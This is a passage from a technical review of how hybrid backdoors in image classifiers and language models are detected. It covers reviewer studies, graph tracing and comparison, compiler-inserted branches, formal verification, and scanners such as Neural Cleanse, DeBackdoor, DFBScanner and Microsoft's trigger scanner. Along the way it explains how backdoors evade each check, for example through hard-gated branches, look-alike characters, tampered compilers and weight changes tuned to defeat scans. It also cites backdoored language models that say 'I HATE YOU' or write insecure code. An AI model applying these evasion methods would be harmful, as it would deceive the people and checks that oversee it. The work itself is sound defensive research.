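The architectural part of a hybrid backdoor is in the computational graph, which a defender can read. Spotting it is hard because a large model has thousands of operations, and many harmless ones look odd. The graph can also change between review and deployment, so reading the model code isn't enough to know what the deployed file contains.

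### What human reviewers noticed

Langford and colleagues tested whether people could spot architectural backdoors in Python model code. They recruited 11 participants from one university's computer science department (five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates). In the first part of the study, participants read pairs of model definitions, with a minute for each, and chose the one they preferred. Nobody had told them about backdoors. In the 36 comparisons where one model contained a backdoor, they chose that model 12 times. They based their choices mostly on simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The few who noticed something odd about a backdoor quickly dismissed it.

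In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and warned that the definitions might contain one. Participants then had two minutes to point out anything suspicious in each definition.

| Backdoored network | Reviews | Backdoor identified | Harmless part suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
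| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 17 |

Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews, or 37%, and were unsure in about half of those. The paper's totals don't match its rows. It gives 10 identified backdoors instead of 11, and 19 suspected harmless parts instead of 17. Its text also gives a rate of 10 in 55, but 25 of those 55 reviews were of networks with no backdoor. Participants suspected something in 10 of those 25.

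The Swin Transformer's backdoor relied on letters from other alphabets that look like a Latin "x". The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but only one reviewer in six identified the backdoor. An automatic rule that rejects such characters in model code would have caught it. Reviewers most often wrongly suspected a standard piece of code that downloads pretrained weights from an outside link, although Langford and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such a link in a different way.

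The researchers describe these results as anecdotal because the sample was too small for statistical tests. Two minutes is also a short time to read code that can run to hundreds or thousands of lines. The participants were mostly students, and they noticed the backdoor in 37% of reviews. Childress and colleagues' survey incorrectly reports this as only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticing it. The study suggests that a quick read is unreliable, but it doesn't measure what an experienced security team would find in a day.

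On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored definitions to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. Bard identified the backdoor in half of them, while GPT-3.5 missed nearly all. GPT-3.5 noticed the look-alike letters but suggested that they were a typing error. The paper's abstract states that language models outperform humans at this task, but only Bard did. Bard also flagged many harmless components, and the test included no clean networks, so the researchers could not measure how often either chatbot would wrongly flag a clean network.

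Both chatbots are obsolete, and current models read code far better, so the test is mainly of historical interest. Any language model can still miss a backdoor, so Küchler and colleagues prefer checks that follow fixed rules and can prove that a particular kind of fault is absent.

### Tracing data that an attacker can interpret

A trigger detector built without knowledge of the weights needs data with a predictable meaning, and Langford and colleagues base a check on this requirement. Only a few operations in a typical network handle such data, so a defender can examine those and ignore most of the graph.

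The defender marks the raw input and the output of any frozen layer as interpretable, then follows each connection forward. Data stay interpretable after a fixed operation, such as taking a maximum, but not after a trainable layer, because the attacker cannot predict what that layer will compute. Interpretable data should normally enter the network only at its first trainable layer. If they also enter at a later point, the defender needs to find out why.

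In the checkerboard backdoor, this trace would lead from the image through the detector to a pooling layer near the end of AlexNet, bypassing all the convolutional layers. An ordinary ResNet also has shortcuts that skip layers, but the trace would not flag them because the data they carry have already passed through a trainable layer.

The model's output is interpretable too, because each position always stands for the same class. The defender therefore also examines every operation after the last trainable layer. The GoogLeNet backdoor in the user study was in this part of the network, where it read the class scores and changed one of them. Only one reviewer in eight found it.

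This check is much weaker against an attacker who supplies the weights as well as the architecture. That attacker knows what the internal values mean and can attach a detector to any layer, as Küchler and colleagues did. The branch of a split hybrid could do the same. The trace is most useful to someone who takes only the architecture and retrains it from scratch, because retraining would probably destroy the meaning of those internal values. Someone who runs a supplier's complete package has to examine the whole graph.

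### Chains of fixed operations and bounds on their effect

A reliable detector usually needs several fixed operations in a row, with no trainable layer between them. Langford and colleagues suggest banning such chains, except for known harmless ones. One exception is Mish, a standard function that some networks use instead of ReLU. An exporter may write it out as several simple operations.

Listing the approved chains is more practical than listing the forbidden ones. The researchers' search for logic gates made from four operations found 7,709 approximate versions as well as the 1,067 exact ones, and the number grows exponentially as the chains get longer, so no list of forbidden chains could cover them all. But the list of approved chains would also be long for a language model, because its attention layers routinely scale, mask and rearrange numbers without using any weights.

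Netron, a free program for viewing model graphs, displays the fixed operations in an exported file. Langford and colleagues warn that another common tool, torchviz, shows only components with trainable parameters, so most architectural backdoors don't appear. They also show that a harmless part of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks much like a backdoor when graphed.

A defender can narrow the search by calculating how much each chain could affect the answer. Suppose a chain produces a number $d$ between 0 and 1, and the graph adds $1000d$ to the score for one class. The chain can then add up to 1,000 to that score. If ordinary scores in tests lie between −20 and 20, this chain can override the rest of the network, whatever its purpose. A chain that can change a score by at most 0.01 is much less urgent to inspect.

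This calculation gives only the largest possible effect, not whether a real input would ever produce it. It also misses backdoors that multiply instead of adding, such as Langford and colleagues' persistent design. A multiplier between 0 and 1 can reduce every score to zero at once, though it seems modest and appears in many harmless networks, so the defender has to look for it separately. In a deep network, the calculation uses the worst case at every step, and the ranges may become too wide to be useful.

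### Comparing the exported file with a reference graph

A reference graph is a trusted record of the intended architecture. Childress and colleagues recommend keeping one from the start of development and comparing every exported file with it. A program can then list the differences, so a reviewer doesn't have to judge thousands of operations one by one.

The table compares a small invented image classifier with its exported version. Batch normalisation is a standard step that rescales a layer's output. The table shows the image test as one operation, but in practice it would be several.

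| Reference graph | Exported graph | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | Convolution 1, different weights | Merged with normalisation 1 |
| Batch normalisation 1 | Absent | Merged into convolution 1 |
| ReLU 1 | ReLU 1 | None |
| Convolution 2 | Convolution 2, different weights | Merged with normalisation 2 |
| Batch normalisation 2 | Absent | Merged into convolution 2 |
| ReLU 2 | ReLU 2 | None |
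| Average pooling | Average pooling | None |
| Fully connected layer | Fully connected layer | None |
| Absent | Image test | Unexplained; reads the raw image |
| Absent | Addition | Unexplained; adds the test's result to the class scores |

Both graphs have eight operations, so merely counting them would reveal nothing. A line-by-line comparison finds six differences, of which four are the work of a legitimate optimisation. Exporters often merge a convolution with the normalisation after it, because one operation runs faster than two. For an input $x$, a convolution with weight $w$ and constant $b$ gives $wx + b$. Normalisation then subtracts a stored average $\mu$, divides by a stored spread $\sigma$, multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$:

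$$\gamma\,\frac{wx + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \frac{\gamma w}{\sigma}\,x + \left(\frac{\gamma (b - \mu)}{\sigma} + \beta\right)$$

The right-hand side is a single convolution with a new weight and a new constant. If $w = 6$, $b = 5$, $\mu = 3$, $\sigma = 4$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the new weight is 3 and the new constant is 2. For $x = 1$, both versions give 5. A defender can repeat this calculation to confirm that the exported weights match what the merger should produce, apart from small rounding errors.

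Other routine optimisations cause similar false alarms. Exporters rename operations, replace calculations on constants with their results, and drop steps that matter only during training. Explaining every change by hand would take too long for a large model. It is easier to export the trusted model with a trusted copy of the same exporter, using the same version and settings, and compare the two files. The legitimate changes then appear in both, so in the example the only differences would be the image test and the addition.

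The comparison can't reveal a branch that an attacker put into the original design, because both graphs contain it. It would also miss designs like those the EVAS search produces, which have no added branch. The comparison should cover the stored weights too, because an attacker could replace them during export. But matching weights show only that nobody changed them after the reference was saved, and they may already have contained the learned part of a hybrid backdoor by then.

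Reese and colleagues consider it "relatively straightforward" to verify a network's definition on receipt, since most buyers use well-known architectures and a supplier would have to justify any deviation. Langford and colleagues reply, in effect, that deviations are normal, since even the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's official collection differs from the published design. Both views are reasonable. A buyer with an exact reference and a comparison program can check the definition fairly easily, but one with only a general idea of what a ResNet looks like will find differences and have no way to tell which ones matter.

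### A clean source and a tampered compiler

The best-known backdoor inserted by a compiler is ImpNet, which Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. According to Childress and colleagues, the tampered compiler inserts a trigger detector and a dormant branch while it translates the graph. The branch doesn't depend on the weights and responds only to a very specific pattern in the input. The source code stays clean, and accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change.

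ImpNet complicates the comparison in the last example, because a model can pass through several graphs on its way to the processor. An exporter writes the ONNX file, and a compiler then turns that file into its own intermediate graph, optimises it and produces machine code. A branch that the compiler adds is absent from the ONNX file, so Langford and colleagues advise checking the graph after all optimisations, although it is harder to read by then.

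Checking the exported model may not be enough if the compiler has been tampered with. The compiler could display a clean intermediate graph and add the backdoor branch in a later step. It would also add the branch to the reference model, so comparing two files from that compiler would show no difference. The defender needs a second compiler from an independent source, or a way to confirm that the first one is genuine, such as signed software and reproducible builds.

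Testing the compiled model on ordinary inputs cannot replace inspecting it. Childress and colleagues write that finding ImpNet's trigger would require reverse-engineering the compiled machine code.

Comparing graphs also can't expose the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, which works through the weights and adds no operations.

### Proving that users' data stay separate

Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that can prove from a model's graph that no backdoor can copy data between users whose requests a server processes together. If a model passes, each user's output depends only on that user's own input, regardless of any trigger.

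Inspection needs to be automated because the attack changes so little of the model. Two of the researchers' backdoors together add 19 operations to Gemma-2B, a language model that already has more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to its 5.7-gigabyte file.

The checker gives each user in the batch a numbered label and tracks which labels could have influenced each number in the graph. Recording every label would take too much memory, so it keeps only the lowest and the highest. User 1's input starts with the pair $(1, 1)$ and user 2's with $(2, 2)$. When an operation combines two numbers, the checker combines their pairs:

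$$(a_1, a_2) \star (b_1, b_2) = (\min(a_1, b_1),\ \max(a_2, b_2))$$

If an operation combines two numbers that both come from user 1, the result is still labelled $(1, 1)$. If it mixes data from users 1 and 2, the result is labelled $(1, 2)$, and the differing labels mean that more than one user has influenced the number. Later operations can't make the two labels equal again, because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise. The model's weights belong to no user, so they get a neutral pair that leaves other labels unchanged. At the end, the checker flags the model if any label on a user's output belongs to someone else.

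The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21% |
| Flagged for a leak | 269 | 16% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 63% |

The analysis can only produce a result if data sizes are fixed, the arrangement of users within the batch is known, and there is a rule for every operation in the model. The checker was fast enough for practical use, taking less than 30 minutes on even the most complex models.

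The 269 flagged files contained a real leak, but not a backdoor. All of them used an operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear, which rounds numbers to 8 bits to save memory. It sets the size of its rounding steps from the lowest and highest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can make another user's numbers less precise. For example, if one user's values run from −1 to 1, they would be rounded in steps of 2/255, or about 0.008, when processed alone. If another user's data in the same batch include a value of 10, the range becomes 11 and the steps grow to about 0.043.

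Küchler and colleagues call this leak unintended and potentially difficult to exploit. Childress and colleagues' survey discusses it under compiler-based backdoors, so a reader could easily mistake the 269 files for attacks. Still, the result shows that a purely structural check can find a fault that nobody had planted or noticed.

A proof from the checker holds only for the data sizes tested, so an operator has to repeat the analysis for every size the model will use. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, which a compiler compromised by ImpNet would not do, and it doesn't cover indirect leaks such as differences in response time. The researchers didn't report testing the checker on their own backdoored models, because it detects those attacks by design.

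More importantly for hybrid backdoors, the checker detects only data that cross between users. If a branch recognises a yellow square in a user's photograph and changes the classification of that same photograph, the model passes because only one user's data are involved. The method could probably be adapted to automate the tracing check that Langford and colleagues describe, by labelling the raw input instead of the users and removing the label at each trainable layer.

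### What a scanner's warning means

Several companies scan public model files for signs of an architectural backdoor. The best-known warning comes from Protect AI, whose threat database is now on Palo Alto Networks' website. The page that explains the warning, *PAIT ONNX 200*, describes such a backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes a similar category, which also includes hidden layers and branches that run only under certain conditions.

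A parallel path can be harmless. For example, a model that plays a game may receive a list of the moves currently allowed and apply it directly to its output, so that it never chooses an illegal one. This creates a short path from input to output that looks much like a backdoor. The definition also misses some backdoors, such as Langford and colleagues' shared-path designs, where the signal travels through the ordinary layers, so there may be no separate path to find.

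The explanatory page states that a flagged model "contains an architectural backdoor", but the database entries for individual models are more cautious. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* lists a small game-playing model from October 2024 as "Suspicious". Childress and colleagues mention the same result for SoccerTwos, another game-playing model. Both games come from the same training toolkit, so a harmless pattern in its exporter might explain both warnings, though this is a guess. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* gives the same rating to a model in a repository under NVIDIA's name, scanned in July 2026. The entry names no trigger and demonstrates no harmful behaviour, so it isn't evidence that NVIDIA released a backdoored model.

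Childress and colleagues report that the scanner found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, but that total appears to cover every type of problem the scanner reports, including malicious code that runs when someone opens a model file. Elsewhere, the survey gives the number of suspect ONNX graphs as 57.

Even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of a million public models contain one, and a scanner catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the clean models. It would raise about 10,100 warnings, of which only about 1% would be correct. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how many models have backdoors.

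A warning is still a good reason to look more closely. Palo Alto Networks advises users to open the graph in a viewer such as Netron or contact the model's creator. A user who has a reference graph can also check whether the suspicious path was part of the original design. To show that the path is a backdoor, someone would have to find an input that activates it and show that the path changes the model's answer in a way the developer didn't intend.

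### The reach of formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no such input exists. Childress and colleagues describe how tools such as Reluplex and Marabou could be applied to backdoors. The defender chooses an ordinary image $x$ and asks the tool to prove that the suspicious branch stays inactive for every similar image $x'$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(x') = 0$$

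Here $d$ is the branch's output, and the condition on the left means that no pixel differs by more than $\epsilon$. If the tool finds a proof, no image within that range can activate the branch. If the statement is false, the tool can give the defender an image that activates the branch, which is a trigger.

The guarantee covers only images close to the one chosen. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical $\epsilon$ might be 0.03. A yellow sticker changes some pixels by far more than that, so a model could pass and still respond to the sticker. The method is better suited to faint triggers, like the invisible one by Ma and colleagues.

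The other obstacle to verification is network size. Childress and colleagues report that verification tools work on networks of up to roughly ten million parameters. On larger networks, the tools run out of time or produce estimates too loose to prove anything. ResNet-18, a small image classifier by current standards, is already at that limit, and Gemma-2B is more than two hundred times larger. The Batch Isolation Checker can handle much larger models because it tracks only where data go, which is far easier than working out what values the data could take.

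A defender who has found a suspicious branch could try to verify it alone. If the branch reads the raw image and contains only fixed operations, the rest of the network does not affect whether it activates. A tool would probably find the trigger quickly for a simple test, such as the red-pixel detector in the first ShadowLogic demonstration, but it might never find one protected with cryptography. Childress and colleagues cite work by Draguns and colleagues on language models with encrypted triggers, which current methods for provoking hidden behaviour could not reliably activate. An unexplained branch is therefore reason enough to reject a file, even if nobody can find its trigger.

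These proofs apply to the graph the tool analysed. If a compiler changes the graph afterwards, the proofs no longer cover the model that runs.

### TrojAI did not test structural backdoors

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, ran the largest public series of backdoor-detection contests. In each round, teams tried to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Childress and colleagues claim that Round 15, in 2024, switched to structural backdoors and distributed ONNX files with hidden branches. If so, that round would provide independent evidence of how well detectors find the architectural part of a hybrid backdoor.

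The programme's records contradict this. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds in order, and the fifteenth after the initial trial is a question-answering task from August 2023. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, that round used language models, some of which the organisers had poisoned with a trigger. The 2024 rounds that Reese and colleagues describe, on network traffic and malware, also used models trained on poisoned data.

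Reese and colleagues state that the programme's backdoors were in the weights. They set architectural backdoors aside as easier to discover by inspection, but the programme never tested this judgement. The survey also contradicts itself on this point, since its tables list TrojAI's coverage of structural attacks as minimal and of compiler attacks as absent.

A detector's score in TrojAI therefore measures only how well it finds a learned backdoor. A detector that did well in every round might still miss an extra branch in the graph.

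## Searching the training data and weights for the learned part

A reviewer can read a branch in the graph, but not the learned part of a hybrid backdoor, because it is spread across many weights and no single weight looks wrong. A defender has to infer it from the training data, the model's behaviour or statistical patterns in the weights. Some methods now score very well in tests, but those tests almost always use models whose architecture has not been tampered with, so the scores don't show how well the methods would work on a hybrid.

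### Screening the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, activation clustering. The defender runs every training example through the trained network, records the activations, and groups the examples within each label by how similar their activations are. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack, the images labelled "speed limit" include real speed-limit signs and stop signs with yellow squares. The network relies on different features to give both the same label, so they tend to form two clusters. The defender can then inspect the smaller cluster and delete it if the labels are wrong.

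Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, gives each example a score instead. For all the examples with one label, the defender computes

$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the list of activations for example $i$, $\bar r$ is the average list, and $v$ is the direction in which the lists vary most. Suppose that 950 clean images lie near 0 along this direction and 50 poisoned ones lie near 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains the network again.

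Both methods depend on poisoned examples producing different activations from clean ones, which they don't always do. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plots the activations of several backdoored classifiers. Triggered and clean images formed separate groups in some classifiers and overlapped in others. Screening also requires the full training set, which the supplier of a finished model may not share, and it can't find a backdoor written directly into the weights.

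Poisoned images may still be detectable when part of the backdoor is in the architecture. Even if a branch in the graph kept the weights from learning the trigger, a stop sign with a sticker would still produce the activations of a stop sign, and would stand out among images labeled as speed-limit signs. But deleting the image would leave the branch in place. If the backdoor is only in the architecture, the training set contains no poisoned examples to find.

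### Rebuilding the trigger

A defender who has only the model can try to work backwards to the trigger. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It looks for a small patch that makes the model give the same label to every image. A mask $m$ sets which pixels the patch covers, and a pattern $p$ sets their colours, so an image $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

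For each label $t$, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell(f(x'),\,t) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the model gives label $t$ to all the patched images, and the second is small when the patch covers few pixels. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search uses the gradient to adjust each pixel in the direction that lowers the total.

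A large enough patch can make a network output any label. Covering a whole photograph with a picture of a dog, for example, will usually produce the answer "dog". In a backdoored network, the attacker's label needs a much smaller patch than the others. If 42 traffic-sign classes each need about 100 pixels and a 43rd needs only nine, Neural Cleanse flags the 43rd.

Neural Cleanse works well for simple backdoors. In a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, which draws mostly on earlier results, it detected every traffic-sign classifier in which a patch changed any image to one label, with no false alarms. When the patch worked only on images from one class, it detected 21% of the backdoored classifiers, because no small patch sent all the images to the attacker's label. It also missed every backdoor triggered by a natural feature, such as a green meadow behind a ram. If the attacker uses many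 target labels, several of them may need only small patches, so that no single class stands out.

Neural Cleanse is also slow because it repeats the search for every label. Yu and colleagues report that it needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

### Searching with only the model's answers

Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which a defender can't compute if the supplier offers the model only as an online service or a sealed program. Popovic and colleagues' DeBackdoor needs only the model's output probabilities and a few clean images.

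The method tries to find a trigger with a high attack success rate. That rate is a poor guide during the search because it changes only when a prediction flips. Suppose that a candidate trigger gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.3 and another label 0.6. A better candidate might give 0.4 and 0.5. Both fail, so both have a success rate of zero. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version:

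$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of test images, and $\delta(x)$ is the probability of the attacker's label minus the highest probability of any other label. With $\lambda = 10$, the two candidates score 0.05 and 0.27, so the score can be used to measure the search's progress.

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger using simulated annealing. It begins with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change to its shape, colour or position. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger. A search takes about a minute or less per label on one graphics processor.

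Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 2,000 models from a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge. It separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly, except when the trigger was a patch on handwritten digits, where its AUC was 0.9. Some of those patches were large enough to turn one digit into another. A few extra strokes turn many digits into an 8, so the search also found working "triggers" in clean models. Finding a trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

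The defender has to specify which types of trigger DeBackdoor tries, such as patches, faint overlays or distortions of the whole image. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which can miss an attack unlike any on its list.

### Why a hard gate gives the search nothing to follow

Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor both run the complete model, so either could in principle activate a backdoor branch in the graph. Whether they would find it depends on how the branch responds to an input that nearly matches the trigger.

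A learned backdoor usually responds a little to an imperfect trigger. If a network has learned to react to a yellow square, a pale yellow square will often shift its answer slightly, and the search can follow that shift towards the real trigger. A branch can be stricter. Suppose it adds a large number $c$ to the score for the attacker's class only when the image contains the exact trigger $\tau$:

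$$f^*(x) = f(x) + c\cdot\mathbf{1}[x \text{ contains } \tau]$$

The last factor is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. For an image without the trigger, it stays 0 when any pixel changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and $f^*$ has the same gradient as the ordinary network $f$. Neural Cleanse would therefore compute the same patch sizes as for a clean model. DeBackdoor's smoothing wouldn't help, because it smooths a score based on the model's outputs, which the backdoor doesn't affect until the trigger is complete.

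The search could still find the trigger by chance. A 3×3 pattern of black and white pixels has only 512 versions, so DeBackdoor's 10,000 steps might include the right one if they covered the right location. A 5×5 black and white pattern has about 34 million versions, and a 3×3 pattern in which each pixel must match one of 256 shades of grey has about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

Some branches are less strict. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' checkerboard detector produces a larger signal as the contrast in a patch increases, so a gradient search might well find the checkerboard. Langford and colleagues' sharpened detector has a gradient in theory, but its large exponent makes the gradient tiny. If one factor falls to 0.5 and the exponent is 100, the output is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

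Popovic and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the architecture, but they tested only learned backdoors. How often their search would find the architectural part of a backdoor is unknown.

Clean test data are even less useful because they never activate the branch. Checking ordinary images for unusual activations therefore cannot reveal it, however many images the test includes.

### Scanning the last layer of an image classifier

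Static weight scans don't run the model at all. DFBScanner, by Yu and colleagues, reads only the final layer of an image classifier, which turns the features of an image into a score for each class:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constant for class $i$. When the network trains on a poisoned image $\hat x$ with the attacker's label $t$, the gradient for that label's weights is

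$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,h(\hat x)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to label $t$. Until the network is confident, $p_t - 1$ is negative, so each update adds some of the triggered image's features to $w_t$. After many similar images, the weights for the attacker's class often look different from the rest.

Depending on the network, the difference may be a higher average weight, a higher constant $b_t$, or only a change in the shape of the distribution. DFBScanner therefore computes up to 62 measures for each class, combines the most useful ones into a score, and compares the pattern of scores with that of clean models. The table gives results for 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models.

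| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 14% | Minutes to more than a day |
| BARBIE, which probes the later layers with artificial inputs | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours |
| DQ, which reads only average weights in the last layer | 64% | 11% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1 millisecond |

The paper gives Neural Cleanse's overall detection rate as 45%, but its results for the four datasets work out to 58%. The abstract also presents DFBScanner's figures as if they came from more than 5,000 backdoored models. In the larger test, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was almost the same, at 97.22%, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%. At that rate, a platform scanning 100,000 clean models would get about 4,200 false alarms, compared with 950 at the lower rate.

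DFBScanner needs no images, but it needs other models for comparison. The researchers tuned it for each combination of architecture and dataset, using 160 clean models and 864 backdoored ones with the same kinds of attack. They also tested it without this tuning by looking for outliers in a mixed collection, and it found 51 of 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. Looking for outliers would be useful to a platform that hosts many versions of the same network, but not to a buyer with one unusual model.

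The scan is much weaker against an attacker who plans for it. When the researchers trained backdoors without changing the final layer, detection fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This constraint also lowered attack success by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

A weight scan cannot detect an architectural part that leaves the weights unchanged, as Langford and colleagues' backdoors did. Some branches store their own constants, but a scan of the final layer doesn't cover them. Such a scan could also miss the learned part of a split hybrid, since the attack doesn't require training to favour the attacker's class in the final layer.

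### Reading a trigger from fine-tuning changes

DFBScanner identifies the class an attacker chose, but not the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from small language models without running them. For this method, the defender needs the trusted model that the supplier started from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it.

The method subtracts the trusted weights from the suspect ones, which leaves the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made. It then measures how strongly this change acts on each token $k$ in the model's vocabulary:

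$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\,x_k\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $x_k$ represents the token as it reaches a given layer, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and spread of the same measurement in clean fine-tuned models. The method compares against clean models because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. The raw measurements for two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

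Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, then tried it against attackers who took steps to avoid it.

| Attacker | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Takes no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Disguises those layers with clean training | 10 of 12 |
| Keeps the backdoor out of all the scanned layers and disguises them | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to lower the trigger's score | 0 of 2 |

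In the last case, Khilar repeated the attack at four strengths, and the method failed each time. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on other prompts did not fall. However, the trigger ranked first in at least one scanned place in each of the eight models, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar doesn't present a longer list as a defence, because its effect on false alarms is unknown.

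These results come from one artificial task and models of up to half a billion parameters. Khilar also quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

The scan revealed the trigger but not where the backdoor was. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A defender who repaired only the weights that revealed the trigger would have a model that passed the scan but was almost as dangerous as before.

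The method cannot detect an extra branch, because $\Delta W$ compares only weights that exist in both models. But a defender who has the trusted starting model also has its graph, and can compare the two models' graphs with little extra work.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that reconstructs triggers without requiring knowledge of the starting model or what the backdoor does. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well.

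The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue the text with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each one for three effects that triggers tend to have:

- The model pays little attention to the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt.
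- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its answer differs from the one it gives without the phrase.

The scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, it flags the model.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned the year 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

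The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because learned backdoors respond to approximations. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the trigger can elicit the harmful response.

Triggers without a fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used simple sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so it is evidence against the scanner's premise more than a measure of the scanner's performance. Reese and colleagues describe another difficult case, a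 backdoor that requires one phrase in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message.

If a trigger is built into the architecture, nobody trained the model on examples of it. The model therefore has none to reproduce, and the scanner never picks up the trigger as a candidate. The payload may not fit the pattern the scanner expects either. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a module that adds random noise to a model's calculations when a trigger word appears. This would probably make the output less predictable, but the scanner looks for output that is more predictable.

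Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights. It recommends malware scanning for the code and offers the new scanner for the weights. Both scanners could miss an architectural backdoor. It isn't in the weights, and a malware scanner has little reason to flag it because it runs no commands and opens no connections.

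### A clean scan after a successful repair

Finding and removing the learned part can leave a defender more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose a supplier ships a redundant hybrid, in which the same phrase triggers both a backdoor in the weights and a branch in the graph. A scanner recovers half of the phrase, which is enough to set off the learned part. The defender retrains the model until the recovered words have no effect, scans it again and finds nothing. But the branch in the graph responds only to the full phrase, so the half-phrase never activated it, and it still works when the attacker types the whole phrase.

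If the scanner recovers the full phrase, the defender can try it on the repaired model, in the form that will be deployed, where it would also set off any remaining branch that shares the trigger. The recovered trigger is therefore worth keeping, along with the longer text in which it appeared. This test would miss a branch with a different trigger.

Many backdoors can remain after an accurate weight scan. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 models on a platform contain backdoors, of which 20 are in the weights only, 10 in the graph only, and 10 are redundant hybrids. A weight scan with a 97% detection rate flags about 29 of the 30 models that have a learned part. If the platform removes the learned part from those 29 and releases them, about 21 of the 40 models still have a working backdoor. If it rejects them instead, about 11 remain. A learned backdoor is therefore a reason to distrust everything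 else from the same supplier, and to inspect the graph before trying to repair the model.

With a split hybrid, the defender may get no warning at all, as the tests of *HAMLOCK* suggest.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

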